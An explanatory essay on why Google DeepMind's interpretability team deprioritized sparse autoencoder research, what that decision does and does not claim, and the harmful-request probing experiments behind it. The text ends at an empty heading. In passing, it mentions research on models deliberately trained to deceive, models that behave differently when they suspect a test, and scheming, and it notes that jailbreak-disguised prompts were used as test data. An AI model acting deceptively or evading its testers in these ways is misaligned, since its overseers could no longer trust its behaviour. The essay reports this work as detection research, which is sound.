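# Reading a lab's deprioritization of a research method as relative to its goals and theory of change

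## Sparse autoencoders and Google DeepMind's decision to work on them less

When an AI lab says that it is deprioritizing a research method, it means that the method is not the best use of that team's effort, given its goals. Readers often take it to mean that the method does not work.

Deprioritization is a team's decision to put less effort into a line of work, with or without ending it. In March 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, announced that it would do less fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are tools for looking inside language models. The team had spent much of the previous year on SAEs. Its decision is unusually well documented because it published both its experiments and its reasons, so outsiders can check the basis for the decision.

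### Looking inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers. It passes text through a stack of layers to predict what follows. For every word or piece of a word, each layer produces a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. These lists are the model's activations. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, which the model might answer using concepts such as Shakespeare, literature and nature. If it does, those concepts should show up somewhere in the activations. Nobody knows in advance where, because developers design the training process, not the mechanisms it produces.

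Mechanistic interpretability researchers use a model's internals to explain its behavior, but they don't all want the same thing from the explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) counts someone as understanding a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to accomplish some other practical goal with the network. Researchers who do ambitious interpretability aim for a nearly complete account of a network, which is probably what predicting its behavior on arbitrary inputs requires. Those who do pragmatic interpretability settle for partial understanding in order to solve chosen safety problems, since catching one kind of bad behavior may require far less.

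The obvious first step in understanding a network is to check what each of its neurons responds to. Researchers who tried this kept finding neurons that respond to unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model needs more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and these patterns overlap. On this view, researchers can't interpret the neurons directly and have to separate the overlapping patterns first. SAEs were the leading proposal for doing so.

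The premise is now in dispute. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that much of the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition. The following month, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that ordinary neurons in language models are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. If that holds up, it removes some of the original case for SAEs. But Google DeepMind made its March 2025 decision for other reasons.

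### What a sparse autoencoder does

An SAE is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the network they are studying. It converts a list of activations into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, and is trained to reconstruct the original list from the longer one. Researchers are mainly interested in the longer list. Each of its entries is called a latent, and a latent is active when its value is above zero.

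In symbols, with $x$ for the activations and $f$ for the latents, the standard version is

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It multiplies the activations by a matrix, adds an offset, and (this is the ReLU) replaces every negative result with zero. The right-hand equation is the decoder, which builds the copy $\hat{x}$. Every latent has its own column in $W_{dec}$, a fixed pattern of activations, and the copy is the sum of the patterns of the active latents, each scaled by how active its latent is. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make

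$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

as small as possible. The squared term measures the error in the copy. $S(f)$ is a penalty for using many latents; in one design from the Google DeepMind team it is simply a count of the active ones. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate. Raise it and fewer latents are active, but the copy gets worse.

For the Shakespeare question, an ideal SAE might return a list with "Shakespeare" at 4, "literature" at 2.5, "nature" at 0.8 and zeros everywhere else. These values are invented, but a realistic list would have many thousands of entries. Hussein and colleagues published a map of 16,384 latents from one SAE, a large share of them related to programming and code.

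Researchers label the latents after training. They collect the passages on which a latent is most active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. If they are all about cats, the latent gets the label "cats". One way to check a label is to have the labelling model use it to predict how active the latent will be on new passages, then correlate the predictions with the real values. Another is steering, in which researchers turn up the "cats" latent by hand, run the decoder, put the altered activations back into the model being studied, and see whether its answers shift toward cats.

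Sparsity is the reason to expect latents to line up with concepts. Suppose a model has many concepts but uses only a few at any moment. Then describing its activations with as few patterns as possible at a time should mean describing them in terms of those concepts, and an SAE trained to use few latents at a time should find them without anyone specifying them in advance. An SAE that worked this well would give researchers a readable version of any activation, including concepts that no one had thought to check for.

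Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE against, and this shaped the work that followed. Researchers could measure how accurately an SAE reconstructed the model's activations and how few latents it used, and improve on both, without learning whether the latents were the right ones.

### What a linear probe does

A linear probe starts from the other end, with a concept that a person has already chosen. Say the concept is "this user is asking for help with something harmful". Researchers gather prompts that fit the description and prompts that do not, label them, run them all through the model, and record the activations at some layer. Then they fit about the simplest classifier there is:

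$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b).$$

The probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and an offset, and uses the function $\sigma$ to convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training sets only the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and leaves the language model unchanged. Once the model has processed the prompt, running the probe takes very little computation.

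Probes are vulnerable to flaws in their labelled data. A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, so if the harmful prompts are also longer than the harmless ones, it may have partly learned to detect length. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations in the activations, which the model may not use.

A probe can detect whether a prompt looks harmful, but it can't detect a property that nobody thought to label. An SAE produces thousands of candidate concepts without labelled data, but "harmful request" may not be among them. Researchers can also combine the two by training a probe on the SAE's latents instead of the model's raw activations. A probe that may use only a handful of latents is called a sparse probe, while an ordinary dense probe weighs every number in the activations. The Google DeepMind team's 2025 test mainly compared sparse probes on SAE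 latents with dense probes on the model's activations.

### From heavy investment to the March 2025 post

SAEs became a main line of interpretability research after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023. In its first progress update, in 2024, the Google DeepMind team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing further basic science on them. The team designed new variants and released Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma models. For most of this period, it judged its progress by the trade-off between how accurately an SAE reproduced its input and how few latents were active.

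Google DeepMind then tested whether SAEs could help with a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability, in this case detecting harmful requests. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs did worse than dense linear probes, the simpler baseline they had to beat to be worth using. They wrote that their probing results alone would not have been enough to make them change course, but several other groups had recently reported disappointing results on related tasks, and the combined evidence was enough. They cut back fundamental SAE research for the time being and kept SAEs as one tool among others.

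The post also named what the team would explore in their place:

- *Comparing models*, or "model diffing". Researchers take two models, often one before and one after some extra training, and look for what changed, much as a programmer reads the edits to a large program instead of rereading the whole.
- *Models trained to deceive.* Researchers build a deceptive habit into a model on purpose. Since they know what is there, they can tell whether a method for finding it works.
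- *Reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Many interpretability techniques assume a single pass through the network and break down on these.

This list is as much a part of the decision as the test result. A researcher who works on improving SAEs for a year cannot work on reasoning models in that time. The opportunity cost of the SAE work is the value of the best alternative given up, so it can rise when a more promising alternative appears, even if SAEs work as well as before.

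### The wider pivot

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025 how his views had changed on interpretability as a whole, not only on SAEs. He had once hoped that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models, but had come to see it as one useful tool among many for safety. The host, Rob Wiblin, summed up the shift as one from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal".

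Google DeepMind's interpretability team formally announced the broader change on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It replaced its guiding aim of complete reverse-engineering with a pragmatic approach. The stated purpose was to help artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) go well.

A theory of change describes the steps by which work is supposed to achieve a final goal. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives roughly this theory for pragmatic interpretability: researchers apply their skills with model internals to concrete problems, this quickly yields tools for monitoring and controlling models, and those tools make a measurable difference to real safety problems such as hidden goals.

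A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that researchers use to track progress toward a goal they cannot yet test. For example, the team wants to stop future models from behaving differently when they notice that someone is testing them. Those models do not exist yet, so the team suggests taking a current model that does this and trying to suppress the behavior. By the same logic, the comparison on harmful requests was also a proxy task, used to help judge whether SAEs were bringing anyone closer to safe AI.

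Google DeepMind did not abandon SAEs after the pivot, and it announced a second Gemma Scope collection three weeks later. But the team's own publications moved on to other subjects. Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, a running list of the team's posts, shows five new ones in June 2026, on topics such as how models behave when they suspect a test and which stage of training gives Gemini its safety properties. The list also includes work on model diffing, one of the directions from March 2025, in an unexpected form. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* compares pairs of models without looking inside either. An AI agent sends both models the same prompts, compares the replies and reports systematic differences. The agent found, for instance, that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro favor different algorithms when asked for a fast way to compute Fibonacci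 numbers.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since described a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by decomposing them. Over the past year, it had moved substantially toward work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The two teams' reasons only partly overlap. Google DeepMind's team had been pleasantly surprised by how much it could learn from reading a model's written reasoning. Lindsey worries that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes tools that read the activations directly more urgent.

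## What "we are deprioritizing this" asserts and what it does not

Someone who hears that Google DeepMind has deprioritized SAEs could draw any of five conclusions. These are easily confused because all five are unfavorable to SAEs, but their meanings are very different. Let M be a method, T a task, B a baseline, A a team and G that team's goals.

1. M fails at T.
2. M does worse than B at T.
3. M is not the best use of A's next unit of effort, given G.
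4. The field as a whole spends too much on M.
5. M does not work, and nobody should pursue it.

Claims 1 and 2 are efficacy claims, which an experiment can settle once someone has specified the task, the baseline and what counts as success. Claims 3 and 4 are priority claims, which an experiment on M alone can't settle because they compare M with the other work people could do.

An unqualified "it doesn't work" usually means claim 5. As used here, claim 5 combines an efficacy claim (M achieves nothing that anyone needs) and a priority claim (no team should put effort into M, whatever the team's goals). A person could accept one without the other, since a drug candidate that has cured nobody so far may still be the most promising thing a lab has.

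Medicine has a similar division. *Issues in the incorporation of economic perspectives and evidence into Cochrane reviews* separates the question "What works?" from "Is it worth it?" and notes that systematic reviews of treatments have mostly addressed the first.

Each row of the table shows which claims follow if the claim at the start of the row is true. Where a claim does not follow, the cell gives a counterexample.

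| If this is true: | 1. M fails at T | 2. M does worse than B at T | 3. M is not A's best use of effort | 4. The field overspends on M | 5. M does not work and nobody should pursue it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. M fails at T** | – | No: B may fail just as badly. | No: A may need M for another task. | No: the field may hardly work on M. | No: M may succeed at other tasks. |
| **2. M does worse than B at T** | No: both may do the job. | – | No: B may be no help with A's main task. | No: the field may hardly work on M. | No: M may beat B elsewhere. |
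| **3. M is not A's best use of effort** | No: M may work, but A may have something better to do. | No: M may be the best tool for T, but T may not matter to A. | – | No: too few other teams may be working on M. | No: M may be another team's best use of effort. |
| **4. The field overspends on M** | No: forty teams may be polishing a tool that works. | No: that tool may also be the best one for T. | No: A may be one of the few teams that should stay. | – | No: the field may need less work on M, but still some. |
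| **5. M does not work and nobody should pursue it** | Yes, if anyone needs T. | No: B may fail just as badly. | Yes. | Yes, if the field spends anything on M. | – |

Every "yes" is in the bottom row, so claim 5 implies most of the others, but none of them implies it. This is probably why the misreading is so easy to make. A team that thought a method was worthless would stop working on it, so when a team stops, readers infer that it thinks the method is worthless. That doesn't follow, but the decision is still weak evidence against the method. Someone who knew only that a capable team had cut back on M should think a little less of M than before. For SAEs, readers don't have to infer the team's view from its decision, because the team wrote down what it believed.

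### Sorting the announcement

Smith and colleagues began their March 2025 post with a short summary whose clauses fall under different numbered claims. "SAEs underperformed linear probes" is claim 2, where T is detecting harmful requests and B is a dense linear probe.

The team concluded that current SAEs do not find the concepts needed to be useful for this task, but it did not write that SAEs failed at it. Whether the team's conclusion amounts to claim 1 depends on the standard for success. The team had decided in advance that it would be encouraged even if SAEs only came close to the baseline, provided they did so in a genuinely different way. SAEs did not meet that standard. They did meet the lower standard of telling harmful requests from harmless ones at all, because probes that used about 20 latents fit the training data and also handled new examples of the same kind.

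Smith and colleagues did assert claim 1 for a much more ambitious task, recovering the one true set of concepts inside a model. They thought SAEs "in their current form" were clearly far from doing this, and they were unsure whether such a set exists. So the post contains at least three answers to whether SAEs work, depending on the task and the standard for success.

The decision itself is claim 3, that the team was deprioritizing fundamental SAE research "for the moment" and exploring other directions. "Fundamental" seems to mean research aimed at understanding and improving SAEs, as opposed to research that uses them for something else. The team kept SAEs in its toolkit. But the word is loose. In an exchange on X that the interpretability researcher Sam Marks copied into the comments under the post, Tom McGrath, who works in the same field, said he was a bit confused, perhaps because people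 differ over what fundamental SAE research is.

"For the moment" limits the decision to the present. The team said it could imagine returning to SAEs if it saw a particularly important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on their core problems.

Smith and colleagues then denied both halves of claim 5, writing that they did not think that SAEs were "useless or that no one should work on them". They went on to recommend further SAE research, which they would have had no reason to do if they believed claim 5. They wanted fewer attempts to improve the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, and more work on why SAEs fall short on practical tasks. They also suggested looking for much cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality.

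The post also makes claim 4, in a hedged form. It uses the word "speculate" when it says the field is over-invested in SAEs, and later softens this to "somewhat" over-invested. It argues that the field's large investment made most sense while people hoped SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability. Once that hope fades, the same investment is harder to justify, even if SAEs are no worse than before. In the exchange that Marks copied, Arthur Conmy, one of the post's authors, called SAEs "underperforming relative to investment from the field". This complaint is about results relative to investment, so either better SAEs or fewer people working on them would address it.

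### The claims that are about SAEs themselves

One prominent statement in the post does not fit neatly under any of the five numbers. Smith and colleagues doubted that SAEs would be a "game-changer" for interpretability any time soon, and thought it plausible that they never would be. They had the same doubt about related techniques built on the same idea. This is an efficacy claim, but it is a forecast, and it concerns the very demanding task of making models easy to read in general.

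This forecast makes the announcement more than a statement of preference. If another group trained SAEs next year that made large models easy to interpret, the forecast would be wrong, whatever Smith and colleagues' goals were. They also gave reasons that concern SAEs rather than Google DeepMind. For example, when a latent is only weakly active, it often does not seem to match its label. A team with different goals can check this, and if it is true, that team has the same problem.

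Some philosophers of science would expect a priority claim to rest partly on claims about what the research is likely to deliver. According to *Rationally warranted promise*, how promising an idea is depends on its prospects of having virtues such as empirical adequacy, explanatory power and coherence. Competent judges weigh these prospects under rules of rationality, so they can do it well or badly. On such a view, "we would rather work on something else" is an incomplete reason for dropping a line of research.

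The forecast's scope depends on what M stands for. The phrase "in their current form" restricts several of the post's statements to SAEs as they were in early 2025. Smith and colleagues were careful here because they found it extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, so they could not say with confidence which flaws future SAEs would have. They pointed to a recent variant, the Matryoshka SAE, in which a fairly small change to the training objective seemed to have substantially reduced two known problems.

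*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) limits its conclusion just as carefully. It compares SAE probes with strong baselines and also reports a negative result, but does not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* says there is not yet much evidence that SAEs are useful "in their current form". The study is not fully independent of the Google DeepMind post, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both.

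Marks thought that M was broader than SAEs. He argued that even an SAE that perfectly decomposed a model's activations might not produce sparse probes that generalize much better than dense ones. If so, the experiment showed that relying on only a few understandable concepts did not make a classifier more robust, but it did not reveal a defect in SAEs. Marks also argued that when a method from outside interpretability performs better, which for him includes a linear probe used only as a classifier, people should conclude that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than they had thought. Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so if linear probes work on it and SAEs do not, that still counts against SAEs.

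Nanda and Marks can both be right, because they are weighing the result for different purposes. Nanda was deciding whether to keep working on SAEs, and why SAEs lost hardly matters for that decision. Marks wanted to know what the loss showed about SAEs.

### The December 2025 restatement

Google DeepMind's interpretability team returned to the decision in December 2025, when it announced its wider turn to pragmatic work. It wrote that it had deprioritized SAE research because SAEs did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment, "not because we thought the technique was useless." By then it considered SAEs a powerful tool for finding things that nobody was looking for, but thought that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset for it.

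The stated reason for claim 3, which is about one team, is claim 4, which is about the field. But claim 4 does not imply claim 3. Suppose forty teams work on M when ten would be enough. Thirty of them should leave, but a team with good tools and long experience might well be one of the ten that stay. Google DeepMind's team, which had built Gemma Scope, could have made that case for itself. Inferring claim 3 from claim 4 requires the further premise that this team could do more good elsewhere.

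The team also considered crowding in some SAE research it was still excited about, such as using SAEs to find evidence that a model is scheming, meaning that it secretly works against its developers. The team said this research was not very neglected. That means other people are already doing it, and is not a criticism of the research.

### Useful for what?

These claims are easy to confuse because "useful" and "worth working on" both depend on a purpose that speakers tend to leave out.

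The standard for applying an adjective can depend on an unstated purpose. The linguist Bylinina calls this a functional standard in *Functional Standards and the Absolute / Relative Distinction*, and contrasts "John is tall for a 3-year old" with "This hat is expensive for a 3-year old". The first compares John with other three-year-olds and implies that he is one. The second doesn't imply that the hat is three years old, but that its price is too high for the implicit purpose of buying a hat for a small child. Similarly, a swimming pool can be a little deep for someone's daughter and fine for everyone else in the family.

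"Useful," which is not one of Bylinina's examples, needs a purpose even more than "expensive" does. Nobody can say how useful a hat is without some idea of what it is for, whereas a shopkeeper can state its price without knowing who will wear it.

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright noted in *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness*, a chapter of *The Varieties of Goodness*, that "useless" can mean having no use for any purpose or having no use for a certain purpose. Smith and colleagues were denying that SAEs are useless in the first sense. Even for the purpose they tested, "useless" would be too strong, because a poor tool still has some use. Von Wright pointed out that when two medicines both cure an illness, the less good one still does the patient good.

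Whether a method is "worth working on" depends on who would work on it and what their goals are. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer propose that pursuing X is rational for Y exactly when it is conducive to a set of goals, Z. Y might be one scientist or a community. The goals must be ones Y can plausibly be said to have, since someone else's goals give Y no reason to act.

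Šešelja and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "conducive": most conducive among the options, or conducive enough to clear some threshold. Claim 3 is that M compared unfavorably with another option. The claim that nobody should pursue M makes more sense as a threshold claim, that M is not promising enough for anybody. A team can therefore drop a method and still consistently call it worth pursuing, as Smith and colleagues did. Scientists often do the same when they judge a rival program to be good for the field but don't intend to join it.

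"Should" works similarly when it gives advice. "To catch the 7:10 train, Ann should leave now" may be true, but "Ann should leave now" is a different statement, which is false if Ann is spending the day at home. "Interpretability researchers should work less on SAEs" also needs a stated goal, and the December post in effect provided one by addressing its advice to researchers who shared the team's goals.

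Such judgments are still objective. Von Wright considers a man who is training to be a good runner and wonders whether to give up smoking. Whether smoking hinders his running is a question of cause and effect, and it has a true answer. That answer may differ for another man with the same ambition, because his constitution might be different. Likewise, two AI labs with the same goal can rightly reach different verdicts about a method if one has access to models or data that the other lacks.

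The confusion between whether a method works and whether it is worth working on is much older than AI. In *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, Lichtenstein (2021) examined cases from sixteenth-century astronomy and twentieth-century geology and biology in which scientists backed rival research programs. Lichtenstein argues that many such disputes, which seemed to be about which theory was more successful at the time, were more directly about which theory would do best later or addressed the most important questions.

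Lichtenstein also reports the philosopher Larry Laudan's argument that a research tradition's promise doesn't always match its past success. Laudan considers a tradition acceptable if it has solved many problems, and worth pursuing if it is solving them at a good rate. So a young tradition with a poor record can be worth pursuing because it is improving fast, while a mature one with an excellent record may have little left to discover.

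### A method that works but costs too much

In final draft guidance published in June 2025, NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to pay for, declined to recommend two Alzheimer's drugs, donanemab and lecanemab. The drugs had been shown to delay progression from mild to moderate disease by four to six months, but NICE judged this benefit too small for the high cost of buying and administering them.

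If the task is to delay the disease, claim 1 is false of these drugs. NICE asserted the counterpart of claim 3, that the health service has better uses for the money. A large enough price cut could reverse that verdict even if nothing new were learned about what the drugs do in the brain.

Priority claims are hard to keep separate from efficacy claims because one can always include the cost in the definition of the task. If T is "delay the disease by enough to justify the price", then the drugs fail at T, and a priority claim has become an efficacy claim. Keeping the two separate requires describing the task without mentioning what else the money could buy.

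Claims 1 and 3 can't always be separated, because whether cost belongs under one or the other depends on the goal. In its December post, Google DeepMind's team discussed inherently interpretable models, which developers design from the start so that people can understand them. The team saw some progress, but no sign that the techniques would become cheap enough for frontier models, the most capable ones at any time. A technique that nobody can afford to use on frontier models fails at the task for a team that wants to understand those models, but it may work well for a university group that studies small ones.

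High cost can also rule out a method that is more promising than any single alternative. Šešelja and colleagues imagine a funder whose strongest candidate, or one of its two strongest, would use up the entire budget. The funder may do better to support two cheaper projects, even if one of them is less promising than the expensive one.

### A method that works for someone else's goal

Smith and colleagues found SAEs fairly helpful for debugging datasets, where they exposed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. Claim 3 might be true of Google DeepMind's interpretability team and false of a team whose whole job is to clean training data, even if the two agree about the result of every experiment. If one team says SAEs work and the other says they don't, both may be right, because each is talking about a different task without naming it.

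Claim 4 becomes much harder to assess in such a world, because it depends on how many teams have which goals and on whose goals count as the field's. No single team can assess it from its own results alone. Two people could agree on everything SAEs can and cannot do and still disagree about whether the field devotes too many resources to them, because one wants a complete account of how networks operate and the other wants a working monitor by next year.

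Having a different goal does not by itself make a method worth using. The data team would still have to ask claim 2's question about its own task. Kantamneni and colleagues also at first found SAEs promising for spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but then got similar results with simple baselines that used no SAE.

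## What the harmful-intent test measured

Smith and colleagues tested whether a sparse probe on SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar prompts than a dense linear probe on the raw activations. They expected any advantage for the SAE probe to appear in the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, where prompts differ in kind from the training examples, rather than on familiar prompts, where a linear probe benefits from its labelled examples.

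A sparse probe has much less room than a dense one to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. If the SAE latents stood for real concepts, such as danger or violence, a sparse probe would have to rely on the few that matter most, and these should still matter when the wording of the requests changes. The team picked the task partly because it seemed to favor SAEs in this way, and partly because they wanted an objective score and a problem that people outside interpretability cared about.

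### The prompts

The test used Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model with about nine billion parameters. The probes read its activations at layer 20, where the team got its most reliable results. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The OOD prompts came from other sources, including a set of prompts that sound toxic but are not.

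To make the task harder, the team then disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are text meant to trick a model into complying, often by asking it to play a role. It also took alarming text and added an instruction that made the whole request innocent, such as counting the words in it. A probe that reacts only to alarming vocabulary would wrongly flag these innocent requests. Training included four jailbreaks and two of the innocent instructions, while two other jailbreaks and two other instructions appeared only in the OOD set.

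The label described the request, not the model's response, so a disguised harmful request counted as harmful even if Gemma would have complied with it. The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kinds, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

### The score

The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name, it has a simple meaning. Pick one harmful and one harmless prompt at random. The AUROC is the probability that the probe gives the harmful one the higher score:

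$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}}).$$

Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC measures only the ranking. A deployed monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and a good ranking does not guarantee that a threshold chosen on old data will suit new data. If every score dropped by the same amount on a new kind of prompt, the AUROC would not change, but the monitor might miss every harmful prompt.

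### The results

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. This result surprised the team almost as much as the SAEs' failure to match it.

Probes that used a single SAE latent did much worse than the dense linear probe and could not even fit the training data. The team then tried probes with between 2 and 50 latents. With about five or more, most of that gap closed, and with about 20 the probes were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt. On the OOD set they were distinctly worse while the dense probe still did well, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted for good SAEs.

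The Gemma Scope SAEs might have done worse than the linear probe because of their training data. They were trained on the chat model's activations on general training text, not on conversations, so they could have missed concepts that matter mainly in chat. To test this, the team trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and, separately, trained the existing ones further on it. Both approaches helped about equally, but the further training closed only about half the gap to the probe. Adding the probe's prompts to that further training made no significant difference.

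The team also removed the limit on the number of latents by training a dense linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. The table shows how much performance dropped.

| What the linear probe read | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kinds | OOD prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| Copy made by the original SAE | 0.00087 lower | 0.0018 lower | 0.048 lower |
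| Copy made by the SAE with extra chat training | 0.0013 lower | 0.0024 lower | 0.039 lower |

Sparsity in the probe cannot explain these losses, because this probe could use everything in the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE had discarded information that the probe needed. The loss was negligible on familiar prompts but more than fifteen times as large on OOD prompts, where the probe ranked roughly one extra pair in 20 or 25 incorrectly.

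### How SAEs helped the linear probe

SAEs contributed to the linear probe's score. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. The team found other accidental formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before running the comparison. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that without this cleaning, the linear probe would presumably have learned these differences too and done worse on the OOD set.

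The team thought this biased the comparison slightly against SAEs. The bias does seem slight, since the dirty data would have hurt the sparse probes too. The question-mark latent was among the best available to them. The team also thought it could plausibly have found the problems without SAEs, given more time.

The cleaning matters more for the claim that linear probes are excellent at this task. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on standard public datasets without this cleaning and got at least 98% accuracy on familiar data. On harmful prompts from other datasets, accuracy fell below 50% in every case and close to zero in several. They then had a language model rewrite harmful prompts to remove the harm but keep the form, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of the rewritten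 prompts, because they had largely learned how harmful requests are phrased.

These are accuracies at a fixed threshold, so they are not directly comparable with an AUROC, and some of the collapse may come from a badly placed threshold. But careful data doesn't entirely remove the problem. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on 450 prompts written so that both the safe and the unsafe ones contained alarming words. On an independent set, the probes still flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. Neither study tested SAEs, so neither changes the ranking of the two methods. They do suggest that linear probes should not be expected to reach 0.999 outside the one carefully prepared dataset that produced it.

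### Why the sparse probes might have lost

Smith and colleagues distinguished three things a probe can learn from its training data: noise, which is specific to the training examples; accidental patterns, which hold across prompts from the same sources but not elsewhere; and the true signal, which holds everywhere. Both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on new prompts from the same sources, so noise was not the problem. The sparse probes must have relied more on accidental patterns or captured less of the signal. The team listed four possible reasons.

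| Possible reason | What it would imply about SAEs |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. | Even a perfect SAE could lose. This may be a fundamental problem, if SAEs do not isolate the concepts people need, or it may only show that "harmful intent" is a fuzzy category that depends on the labellers' values. |
| The SAE did not learn the relevant concepts cleanly. | Current SAEs are not good enough, but better ones might be. |
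| Some of the relevant concepts are missing from the SAE altogether. | Again, better SAEs might win. |
| The SAE represents accidental patterns just as well as the true signal. | A sparse probe has no reason to prefer the signal, but researchers could improve it by removing suspicious latents. |

The team guessed that several of these were true at once and said it was hard to draw a clear conclusion, though some of its own evidence helps a little. The losses on copied activations show that the SAEs dropped relevant information, which fits the idea of missing concepts. The team also noted that it would be odd for a linear probe to generalize so well if harmful intent were merely a fuzzy category. Removing suspicious latents might not have helped much here, because cleaning the dataset had already removed some of the patterns they would have tracked.

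### The same contest on 113 datasets

A single task can be unrepresentative, but Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader comparison at about the same time. They used 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a piece of text. The questions ranged from easy ones, such as whether a phrase appears in the text, to hard ones, such as whether a headline had run on the front page. They ran the main experiments on Gemma 2 9B, again at layer 20, and repeated the core ones on a Llama model.

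They tested whether someone who already has good probing methods would gain anything by adding SAE probes, an approach they called the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they trained five kinds of standard classifier on the raw activations, chose the one that did best on validation data, and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and chose again. They measured the benefit of having SAEs as any rise in the test score.

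The separate test data matters because anyone who tries enough methods will find one that wins by luck. The researchers had nearly mistaken such luck for a real advantage. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes their early excitement at SAE wins on very noisy datasets. They had found those wins by picking whichever method scored best on the test data, and when they had to choose using validation data, they could not reliably pick the winner.

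With plenty of clean, balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to do badly here, since an SAE loses information and its supposed advantage is small when data is plentiful. So they tried four harder conditions:

- *Scarce data*, with as few as two training examples. SAE probes brought no average improvement.
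- *Unbalanced classes*, where as few as 5% of the examples were positive. Again there was no average improvement.
- *Wrong labels*, with up to half of them flipped. Validation data is unreliable here, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the ordinary linear probe. The linear probe did better on average.
- *Changed inputs*, such as text translated into another language, on eight datasets. This is the closest match to the harmful-intent test, and the linear probe again generalized better.

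Kantamneni and colleagues also examined an earlier result in favor of SAEs. Researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting prompts related to biological weapons, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni's team had been reading only the last word or word piece, and SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. When the team let SAE probes use the whole prompt while the baselines still read only the end, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines were also given a good way to use the whole prompt.

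Some of their follow-up work bears on why sparse probes generalize badly. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on prompts translated into French because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent represented some English words rather than the concept a person would expect from its label. The researchers also had a language model rank latents by relevance, and dropped those that looked accidental. This raised the AUROC on changed inputs by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, but did not help on a third. These gains were small compared with the drop caused by changing the inputs. Narrow latents seem to have been a bigger problem than accidental ones, at least on these tasks.

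A commenter on the takeaways post pointed out a weakness in the design. The researchers used the same layer for every dataset, although a model may represent some concepts clearly only at other layers. A dense probe can compensate by combining many weak clues, but a sparse probe cannot. One of the researchers replied that this was a fair point but doubted that it made a big difference.

### Results that went the other way

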